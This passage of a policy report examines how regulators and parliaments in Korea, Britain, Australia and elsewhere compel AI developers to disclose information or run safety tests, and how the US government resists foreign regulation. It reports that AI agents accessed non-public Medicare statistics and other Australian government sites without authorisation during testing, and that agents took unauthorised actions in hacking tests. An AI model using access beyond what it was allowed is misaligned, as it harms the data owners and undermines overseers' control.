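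In April DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to that company, published a Korean privacy policy and let users refuse the use of their prompts for training. The app returned to Korean stores at the end of the month. The commission got these changes without a fine, although it had no more physical power over DeepSeek than Italy had. DeepSeek may have wanted Korean users more than Italian ones, or may have learned from its mistake in Rome. The Korean regulators did their most useful testing without DeepSeek's help, by watching what the app sent over the internet, but they could not have learned what the model could do that way.

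Other European regulators have had less success. About a dozen are investigating DeepSeek in parallel, because it has no EU establishment that would make one of them the lead regulator. DeepSeek ignored Berlin's data protection commissioner, who in June 2025 reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator, which takes the lead on X in Europe, went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May and August, and it later made that commitment permanent. The regulator changed a frontier developer's training data, but only by restricting what could be used.

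In January 2026 people used Grok to turn photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images and post them on X. Regulators responded under the laws they already had.

- Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of four days for an explanation. X met it, and Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January.
- The European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, then opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act.
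- The ICO announced investigations of X and xAI on 3 February, and Ireland's regulator opened its own later that month. Both concern the use of people's photographs without a legal basis.
- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether, and restored it within a few weeks after X promised new safeguards.

X first limited image generation to paying users. In mid-January it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It made both changes before any regulator had ruled. Public anger and the threat of more blocks probably prompted them as much as the notices did, but the notices gave officials quick access to the company's explanations, which are not public.

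The images were a visible harm involving personal data and illegal content, so several older laws applied. A model's ability to find unknown software flaws involves neither, and the public usually doesn't see it before an attack.

### Britain's competition authority can order a test

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA new powers over the largest technology companies. Section 69, in force since 1 January 2025, lets the CMA order a person to "obtain or generate" information that does not yet exist. An information notice may require its recipient "to perform a specified demonstration or test". The CMA can also require a company to treat some of its users differently for a while to see what happens. The power covers information stored abroad.

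The CMA's power to require a company to perform a test appears to be one that AISI lacks. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover and further daily penalties. Section 71 (*Power of access*) also lets the CMA enter the premises of a company that has not complied and watch it perform the test, but only if the CMA has designated the company or is investigating it for a breach.

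However, the CMA can use section 69 only for its "digital markets functions", which are mainly deciding which companies have "strategic market status", setting rules for them, and checking that they obey. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a company gets that status only after an investigation finds that it has "substantial and entrenched market power" and a position of strategic significance in a particular digital activity. The activity must be linked to the UK, which under section 4 can mean that it has a significant number of UK users. A turnover threshold excludes smaller firms.

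A company therefore comes under these rules because it is powerful, regardless of how safe its models are. The CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, including the AI-written summaries above search results but leaving out the Gemini assistant for the time being. The CMA could probably order Google to run a thousand searches and show how often the summaries favour Google's own services, but it could not use the same section to find out whether Gemini gives good advice on growing viruses.

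Section 69 does not limit notices to designated companies. If the CMA were investigating whether to designate an AI assistant, it could send a notice to OpenAI or Anthropic and might ask for a demonstration of how hard switching is for customers. The BMW dispute concerned companies abroad. McQuail, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* that the CMA may now demand information from such companies if they are under investigation, are party to a merger or have a "UK connection", which the Act defines broadly.

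### Ofcom's tests

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require any information it needs for its online safety work, including by ordering a company to carry out a test. Under section 100, it can also make a company let Ofcom staff watch remotely, in real time, how the company's algorithms operate or what a test produces. These powers are closer to what AISI does than the CMA's power is, because officials can design the test and watch the results as they come in. Ofcom must use these powers proportionately, and section 102 requires each notice to explain why Ofcom wants the information. Ofcom's guidance on information gathering treats notices that require a test separately from ordinary ones.

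Ofcom's penalties are heavier than the CMA's. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can require it to name a senior manager, who may be criminally liable if the company does not answer. These powers do not solve the problem of collecting fines from companies abroad. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its notices, and the site's lawyer said it would not pay.

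The Act covers services rather than models. Its main category, defined in section 3, is the "user-to-user service", on which one user may encounter content that another has generated or uploaded. The Act also covers search engines and sites that publish pornography. X is a user-to-user service, but a chatbot that talks to one person at a time may fall outside the Act unless it searches the web or lets users share what they make. Ofcom therefore investigated X over the Grok images, but said in February 2026 that it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created them. Ministers promised that month to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

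### A request for a bioweapons test

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical American developer with a London subsidiary, declines to let AISI test its newest model. Ministers fear that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. They ask the ICO, which is independent of them but willing to help, to send Alder an information notice demanding the results of its biology tests.

Alder has British users, so data protection law covers it and the notice can validly reach it. But the ICO may demand only what it reasonably needs to carry out its duties under that law. Alder's biology questions contain no personal data, and a model does not misuse personal data by explaining how to culture a pathogen. Alder appeals to the First-tier Tribunal. The appeal normally suspends the duty to answer, and Alder would almost certainly win.

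The ICO could not make the notice lawful by finding a privacy reason for it afterwards. English courts do not let officials use a power for a purpose Parliament did not give it. In *Congreve v Home Office* (1976), the Court of Appeal stopped the Home Office from threatening to revoke television licences to make people pay a higher fee, although the minister's power to revoke them appeared unlimited. An email in which a minister asked the ICO to get the biology results would be good evidence for Alder.

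The ICO could stay within its powers by narrowing its request to Alder's impact assessment and its tests of whether the model reveals personal details from its training data. If Alder responded with a single report on all its safety tests, that report might include some biology results, but Alder's lawyers would more likely remove them.

The CMA would do no better, since a model's knowledge of biology has no bearing on market power. Ofcom has a more promising route. Collecting information useful to terrorists is a crime in Britain, and the Online Safety Act requires services to protect users from terrorist content. If Alder's chatbot lets users share conversations, Ofcom could order a test of whether its safeguards stop people from posting instructions for a biological attack. This would be a safety test of a frontier developer's product under existing law, but it would cover only the public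 version, with its filters on, and Ofcom would have to judge how the service handles shared content. Ofcom would have no good reason to demand a "helpful-only" version or an unreleased model, which is not yet part of any service.

If Ofcom nonetheless ran its test and got worrying results, its duty of secrecy under the Communications Act 2003 would stop it from simply sending them to AISI, which has the scientists who could interpret them. The duty has an exception for disclosures that help ministers and certain public bodies with their functions under a list of Acts. AISI is part of a minister's department, but no Act gives it any functions, so the exception is unlikely to apply. Having no statute therefore also makes it hard for AISI to receive information that other bodies have compelled firms to provide.

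Another exception lets Ofcom disclose information to help with its own work, so it could hire AISI's staff as experts to run or interpret the test. They would see the results but could use them only for Ofcom's investigation, and Alder would argue that a note to colleagues or ministers about the model's biology capabilities went beyond that. Ofcom could also disclose evidence of a crime to help a criminal investigation. This would cover evidence that a user was planning an attack, but probably not evidence that a model might assist one.

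The CMA works under a similar ban on disclosure in the Enterprise Act 2002, and its officials can go to prison for breaking it. The ICO has slightly more freedom, because the Data Protection Act 2018 permits a disclosure that is necessary in the public interest, after weighing the interests of the people and companies concerned. A grave and specific danger might meet that test, but a general wish to keep AISI informed would not.

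These bans also encourage companies to answer frankly. Regulators can sometimes consider matters outside their own field. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice allowed Germany's competition authority to consider whether a company had broken privacy law, as long as it needed to do so for its own decision and consulted the privacy regulators. A British regulator could likewise look at a model's dangers where its own statute makes them relevant, but only to carry out its duties under that statute.

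### Australia's parliament questions OpenAI

Unlike regulators, a parliament can ask about any subject. In August 2026, Australia's parliament set up a joint committee on AI with 12 members from both houses. The following month, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a web portal linked to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June while looking for answers during a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI found out in August and emailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company said the agent did not reach personal health records. OpenAI's agents also accessed data on other Australian government websites, at least five in all.

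The committee could not have forced anyone to come from California, since a parliament's summons has no more force abroad than a regulator's. Sam Altman declined to attend. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, and Anthropic's witnesses joined by video. A British parliamentary committee faced the same limit in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg refused to testify about Facebook. Later that year, its members learned that the founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook was visiting London. They had an officer of Parliament escort him to Westminster and made him hand over internal Facebook papers that a Californian court had sealed.

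Kwon apologised. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone, and conceded that this was wrong. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not written to disclose it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' behaviour, and was spending over half a million US dollars a day to have its models search the records for more cases. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors training in real time, which had let it report a new breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian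 cases.

The committee could not check any of this because it had no access to the transcripts or the model, and a company that reviews its own records decides what counts as an incident. Even so, the committee got public answers from senior people about a model that no customer could use, within four weeks of OpenAI's email. Regulators' correspondence with companies usually stays secret, so Australians learned more about this incident from the hearing than they would have from an information notice. OpenAI had strong reasons to be open, since it wanted the Australian government's goodwill and changes to copyright law that would let it train models there.

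On 12 October the committee sent early advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also proposed that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. This condition offers companies something they want in exchange for access and does not require legal power over anyone abroad, but it gives Australia no leverage over a company that trains its models in Texas.

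The final report was released on 24 November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Its 46 recommendations alone change no law, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), though the government had promised mandatory requirements two weeks before the release. For companies that train abroad, the committee suggested that foreign AI safety institutes could do the evaluating, which would leave Australia relying on access that other governments had obtained. It also recommended barring regulators from using a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, while still letting them investigate independently. The committee had just heard a company explain why it had waited to report, and was willing to give up some penalties to get earlier reports.

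## US government opposition to foreign regulation of American AI firms

A country that sets its own AI policy, as Australia's inquiry recommended, may face objections from the US government as well as from the companies. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has used trade, visa and consumer protection law against foreign rules for American technology firms. Most of these measures concern digital taxes or online speech, and only a few concern AI models. The two that did most to stop foreign testing, the export order of June 2026 and the September request to hold models back from AISI, were addressed to American developers rather than to foreign governments.

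### The memorandum of February 2025

On 21 February 2025, Trump announced in the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025) that the United States would respond with tariffs and other measures if a foreign government imposed a fine, tax or other burden on American companies that was discriminatory, disproportionate, or meant to take their money or intellectual property. He told the US Trade Representative to decide whether to reopen investigations of digital services taxes in six countries, including France and the UK. These taxes take a few per cent of large technology companies' local revenue. He also ordered an inquiry into whether EU or British rules pushed American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech.

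Trump's memorandum instructs American officials and doesn't bind anyone abroad. It doesn't mention AI, but it tells officials to consider any foreign practice that "could require a United States company to jeopardize its intellectual property". An order from the EU's AI Office for a model's weights would fit that description better than most of the taxes and speech rules Trump had in mind.

### The American complaint and the replies

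The US government objects that foreign rules single out American companies economically. Digital taxes and platform laws usually apply only to companies above a high size threshold, most of which are American. It also objects that foreign speech rules can affect Americans, because a company running one service worldwide may find it simplest to apply the strictest country's rules to everyone. Critics of Britain's Online Safety Act add that Ofcom's first four social media targets under it were all American, a point made in a lawsuit quoted in Techdirt's *When Trolls Take On Tyrants*.

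The European Commission replied in August 2025 that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. The EU's platform rules also bind Chinese companies such as TikTok. Ofcom answered, in a post reproduced by LBC, that the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and doesn't require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere see. That is correct about the law, but companies may still do more than it requires because a single global policy is cheaper to run than separate national ones.

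A law on AI testing would attract the complaint that foreign rules fall mainly on American firms, since nearly every Western developer it covered would be American. The complaint that foreign rules affect American users applies poorly to testing. Letting officials examine a model changes nothing for those users, though a later order to retrain it might.

### Tariffs after the Supreme Court's ruling

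In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The threat was plausible because in July he had ordered an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly citing Brazilian court rulings against American social media platforms. In both cases he could act immediately because he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which he claimed let him set a tariff of any size on any country.

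On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The same day, Trump invoked a different statute, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends them. That statute is meant for balance-of-payments problems and is poorly suited to retaliating against one country's digital law.

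Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is better suited to this purpose. It covers foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce, and it sets no maximum tariff. But the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, must first investigate, consult the other government and hear from the public, which normally takes up to a year. Greer said after the ruling that he would open investigations on subjects including digital taxes and discrimination against American technology companies. Tariffs now take longer to impose, which gives the other government time to negotiate. They may also be harder to overturn in court, because Congress plainly gave Greer this power.

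Section 301 also allows fees and restrictions on foreign services. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative named European companies that it might target if the EU did not change how it treats American firms, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. A European AI developer could therefore face US fees or restrictions because of EU policy toward American companies.

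### Promises in trade deals

Some governments have made promises about digital rules in return for lower tariffs. In an August 2025 joint statement, the EU agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to charge network usage fees, which telecoms companies want online services to pay for the traffic they generate. Korea promised in November 2025 that its rules on platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. Neither text refers to AI testing.

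Two US trade agreements limit when a government can demand a company's source code. Under the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, no party may demand access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling the software. Japan accepted a similar rule in a 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States. Both agreements let a regulator demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. Canada or Japan could probably demand code while investigating one developer, but a law requiring every developer to hand over its code before launch would be much harder to defend. The agreements don't mention model weights, which are numbers rather than code, so it is uncertain whether the rule protects them.

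The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal of 18 September 2025 covered AI testing. The two governments promised to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, including between AISI and CAISI. The deal is a non-binding memorandum, and the governments tied it to progress on a wider trade agreement they had reached in May. In December 2025 newspapers reported that the United States had suspended the deal. They attributed this mainly to frustration over trade barriers such as food standards, and some also mentioned Britain's digital rules. None reported a complaint about AISI. The two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven months later, so the dispute did not end their work together, whether or not the deal had resumed by then.

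### Visa bans and support for X

On 23 December 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. US immigration law lets him exclude foreigners whose presence could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy. The best known was Thierry Breton, who had championed the Digital Services Act as a European commissioner. The others ran groups that campaign against hate speech and disinformation, and two of them were British. One, Imran Ahmed, was a US permanent resident, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

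President Macron called the visa bans intimidation. The British government was milder, saying that every country may set its own visa rules but that it supported the institutions working to keep the most harmful content off the internet. Rubio objected to what he called censorship, and none of the five people banned had tested AI models. A similar ban on people who test them would do more harm, however, because AISI's staff need to visit CAISI and the Californian developers.

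The bans came 18 days after the Commission fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. X challenged the fine in the EU's courts, and the US government has announced that it will join the case on Musk's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. This is the most conventional of the American measures because it leaves the decision to European judges. The US government might also support an AI developer that challenges an order to hand over its model weights.

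### The consumer regulator's warning

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has warned companies that obeying a foreign government may be illegal. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen of them on 21 August 2025 (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025, *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*). The recipients included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

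Ferguson's published letter relied on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. He reasoned that a company deceives its customers if it promises them security and then weakens it to please a foreign government. He argued that censoring Americans to comply with a foreign law could also be deceptive, because they do not expect it. He named the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act and Investigatory Powers Act. British ministers had reportedly used the Investigatory Powers Act to order Apple to give them access to encrypted data. He did not mention the EU's AI Act, though its duties for general-purpose models had begun three weeks earlier. He asked the companies for meetings but imposed no penalty, and the FTC doesn't appear to have sued anyone for obeying a foreign law.

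A developer that lends testers a copy of its model without safeguards does not deceive its American customers, so Ferguson's theory hardly applies to testing. It could apply to changes that regulators require afterward. If the AI Office made Alder, the hypothetical American developer, reduce a systemic risk, Alder might find it easiest to retrain the one model it sells everywhere. American users would then get different answers because of a European order.

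In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers its AI's answers to comply with a US state's law, according to the National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*. The proposal was aimed mainly at Colorado, but the FTC's reasoning would also apply to a European law. Alder could reduce the risk by telling users that it had changed its AI's answers, since the charge rests largely on concealment, or by selling Europeans a separate version.

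### 4chan's lawsuit

Private companies have also tried to use American courts against a foreign regulator. 4chan, the message board that refused to pay Ofcom's fines, and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in Washington, DC, in August 2025. According to Mondaq, 4chan argued that Ofcom should have sent its notices through the mutual legal assistance treaty instead of by email, and that the Online Safety Act violated the US Constitution's protections for free speech and due process and against unreasonable searches. Ofcom answered that it was immune as part of a foreign state, according to MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025).

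Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed with Ofcom on 15 September 2026. The forums, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, had relied on an exception for a foreign state's commercial activity, but he found that it did not apply because Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses don't do (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide the constitutional questions. He wrote that the forums had failed because they wanted to "use American courts as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

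American firms may be well protected from foreign fines. Contreras added that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Those remarks were not part of his decision, but 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), treats them as the real result in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. He quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, telling MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way there would come a point where "we won't be able to recover that money". According to reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act, and three of the sites that had not paid were still running unchanged.

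Byrne's own figures suggest that refusal is rare. He counts about 200 American platforms that received orders from Ofcom, of which four refused, all of them his clients. They can refuse because they have nothing to lose in Britain. Meta, TikTok and X instead contested Ofcom's information notices in London, arguing that the demands for content moderation data were disproportionate. The High Court rejected their case on 30 October, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have offices and paying customers in Britain, so they would be more likely to follow Meta's example than 4chan's.

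### The bills against foreign orders

Byrne also drafted the GRANITE Act, which would write into statute the defense that Contreras allowed and add the right to sue that he refused. Its House version would bar American courts from enforcing a foreign judgment, fine, order or demand under a foreign censorship law, according to the R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). Congress passed similar limits on enforcing foreign libel judgments in 2010.

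The bill would also remove foreign governments' immunity from suits by Americans. According to the Cato Institute's *The GRANITE Act*, an American could sue as soon as a foreign state served an order or demand, while a rival bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, would require a foreign court to impose a penalty first. The institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers such bills to tariffs, which it says would harm Americans. It concedes that other countries might retaliate by opening their courts to suits against American officials.

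Neither bill has come close to passing. By 19 November 2026 the GRANITE Act had one cosponsor in the House, Thomas Massie, who had already lost his party's primary. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, according to a campaigner's newsletter, *America Has 46 Days to Draw the Line Against Foreign Censorship* (2026). Several states have considered their own versions, and Wyoming's House passed one by 46 votes to 12. The Wyoming bill probably went no further, since supporters were still citing the House vote in November instead of an enacted law.

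If Congress passed such a bill, it would protect speech, but an order to submit a model for testing does not censor anyone. A developer could argue that a model's answers are speech and that an order to produce them is compelled speech. American courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech, and the compelled speech argument would be weak when only a handful of officials see the answers. An order to stop a model from giving certain answers would be much closer to what the bill would forbid.

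### Objections to AI rules themselves

American officials have criticised foreign AI rules, usually without using any legal power. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several governments opposing the code of practice for general-purpose models, then in draft.

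At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The secretary-general, António Guterres, had earlier called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Both speeches concerned worldwide rules, so it remains unclear how he would react to a national testing law.

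### Which foreign rules changed

The clearest American success was over Canada's digital services tax. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax, and two days later Canada dropped it, hours before the first payments were due. The Canadian government said it was doing so to restart the talks. Britain faced the same demand and kept its tax in the trade deal it made in May 2025.

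US pressure also partly worked on encryption. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped its order to Apple after months of talks with American officials. British ministers reportedly issued a new order weeks later that covered only British users' data. They seem to have given up access to Americans' accounts but kept the power to issue such orders.

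On speech regulation, the EU fined X despite the tariff threats, and Ofcom went on fining American sites. Washington wanted less enforcement, but in June 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, asked Ofcom for an urgent review of its enforcement because she thought it needed to do more.

The evidence on AI is less clear. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission had drawn up its work programme before the speech and the proposal had been stuck for some time, so the suspicious timing may be a coincidence. Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, denied that American pressure was the reason.

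The EU's largest retreat came in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for AI systems in sensitive areas from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The EU adopted the delay in 2026. A senior official had told the Financial Times that Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act, but European companies had also lobbied publicly for a delay. In July 2025, more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards companies needed to comply were also late.

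The choice of which duties to delay also suggests that the delay had causes within the EU. It mostly helps companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, many of them European. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Despite the American letter, the Commission published the code of practice, including its chapter on safety testing, in July 2025. It gained its power to order access to models on schedule in August 2026.

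Korea promised companies at least a year without fines when its AI law took effect in January 2026. Local lobbying is a more likely explanation for this than US pressure. Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready, and Korea's November 2025 trade promise to the United States concerned platforms and network fees.

The best evidence that American pressure affected a testing law comes from Britain. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing three Labour sources, that ministers had delayed their promised bill on AISI's powers partly to align with the Trump administration. Britain also joined the United States that month in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. The sources were anonymous, and ministers had other reasons to wait, including hopes for investment and a copyright dispute with musicians and publishers. Nobody has produced evidence of an American demand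 that Britain drop the bill. If the report is right, ministers delayed it partly because they expected the United States to object, and the United States did not need to impose a tariff or visa ban.

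## Statutory testing powers considered or adopted outside the EU

The bill that British ministers reportedly delayed in February 2025 followed a pledge in Labour's 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the pledge in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and move AISI out of his department into a separate public body.

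### Britain's missing bill

The promise had narrowed by January 2025, when the government replied to the Commons science committee. According to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the leading developers. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Such an Act could protect AISI's budget and define its purpose without giving it the power to issue orders.

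The consultation does not appear to have taken place. In the summer of 2025 ministers talked of a larger bill that might also deal with copyright, and that July Feryal Clark neither promised AISI statutory powers nor ruled them out. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan replied that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to UK Parliament, though the question concerned only the small minority with such capabilities.

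Narayan became more open to legislation that summer. On 8 July he told MPs that it could eventually form part of the government's approach, eWeek reported. He made similar remarks to Reuters in August, and IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* called them among the clearest signs yet that ministers were prepared to legislate if the voluntary system failed. He did not specify what would count as failure.

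In a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", although Anthropic's decision that month to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI seemed like a good case for statutory testing powers.

Ministers did reject one proposal that month, from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, to let the state order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. The government replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). This is a reasonable objection to a shutdown power but a much weaker one to a testing power, because Britain can prepare for what a model does even if it cannot stop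 the model.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator and heavier duties for riskier systems in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, with a second reading scheduled for 13 November. Such bills rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would go little further.

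### What MPs recommended in November 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. The committee listed the lack of "statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British law. It wants to require developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators "meaningful access", according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A material change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

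A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce these duties. It could require independent checks of a company's claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would use technical evidence from AISI to decide which risks the country should accept. The committee wants the bill in the next parliamentary session, so it would be unlikely to become law before late 2027 or 2028.

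"Meaningful access" could mean anything from an API account to a copy of the weights. The European Commission and the industry argued for months over this, and a British bill would have to settle it or leave it to the regulator. Parliament would also have to decide what is to be tested. eWeek points out that a test could cover the model alone or an agent with internet access, software tools and passwords. Testers who only sent questions to a model would probably have missed the unauthorised actions that agents took in AISI's hacking tests in July.

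Parliament can bind foreign companies, though enforcing an order against them is harder. The committee was therefore too pessimistic about the law when it described most of the leading developers as beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach" because they are American or Chinese. It also wants ministers to publish objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency within three months, including cooperation on model access. It does not want a British law delayed to wait for a treaty.

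Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, and no formal reply to this one had appeared by early December. The best indication of the government's view came from Andy Burnham, the prime minister, at the Commons Liaison Committee in late November. He called for international agreement on four principles, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the G20 presidency. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, whereas the MPs had wanted him to be able to require their cooperation.

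### Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has gone further than Britain. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and expressly covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It excludes AI used solely for defence or national security.

The safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, that also meet further conditions, such as how serious their risks are. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The developer reports these results itself, and the Act does not give Korean officials a general right to run their own tests on the model.

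A foreign company with no address in Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds:

- worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- AI service revenue of 10 billion won (about $7 million)
- an average of a million daily users in Korea over three months.

The representative submits the safety results and deals with the ministry, and the law treats certain breaches by the representative as the company's own.

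If the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can demand documents, and its officials can enter the company's premises to inspect records and facilities. The power of entry doesn't help when the premises are outside South Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the Act allows fines only for ignoring an order to correct a breach, failing to appoint a representative, or not telling users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI. A developer that didn't submit its safety results would first get an order and could be fined only for disobeying it. The EU could fine Alder, the hypothetical American developer, up to €1.2 billion for refusing access.

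The Act also gives Korea's AI safety institute a basis in law, but no power to demand models. Korea has therefore done roughly what Britain promised in January 2025, but its institute still did not receive Mythos that April.

### Japan's Act and Canada's abandoned bill

Japan passed a law on AI research and use in May 2025. It requires companies to cooperate with government AI policy but sets no penalty for refusing. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance, advice and information. A new headquarters led by the prime minister can ask outside organisations for documents and explanations, but a foreign developer can decline without being fined. Japanese officials have long relied on formal advice that companies follow to protect their relationship with the government, so the law may influence firms with large businesses in Japan even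 without penalties.

Canada considered much stronger powers in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill the government introduced in June 2022. The act covered "high-impact" systems traded across borders and left the government to define "high-impact" later. A minister could have demanded a company's records. If the minister had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, they could have ordered the company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor at its own expense, then to carry out the auditor's recommendations. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop offering a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for the most serious offences would have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

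An audit order would have been the closest thing to a compulsory safety test in any of the three countries, though the company would have chosen the auditor. In 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems, but critics still objected that the government had consulted too little and left too much to later regulations. The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Evan Solomon, AI minister under Trudeau's successor, said that year that Canada would put less emphasis on regulation. Canada can ask a foreign developer to cooperate with its institute, but it has no AI law that compels cooperation.

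### Access as a condition of sale

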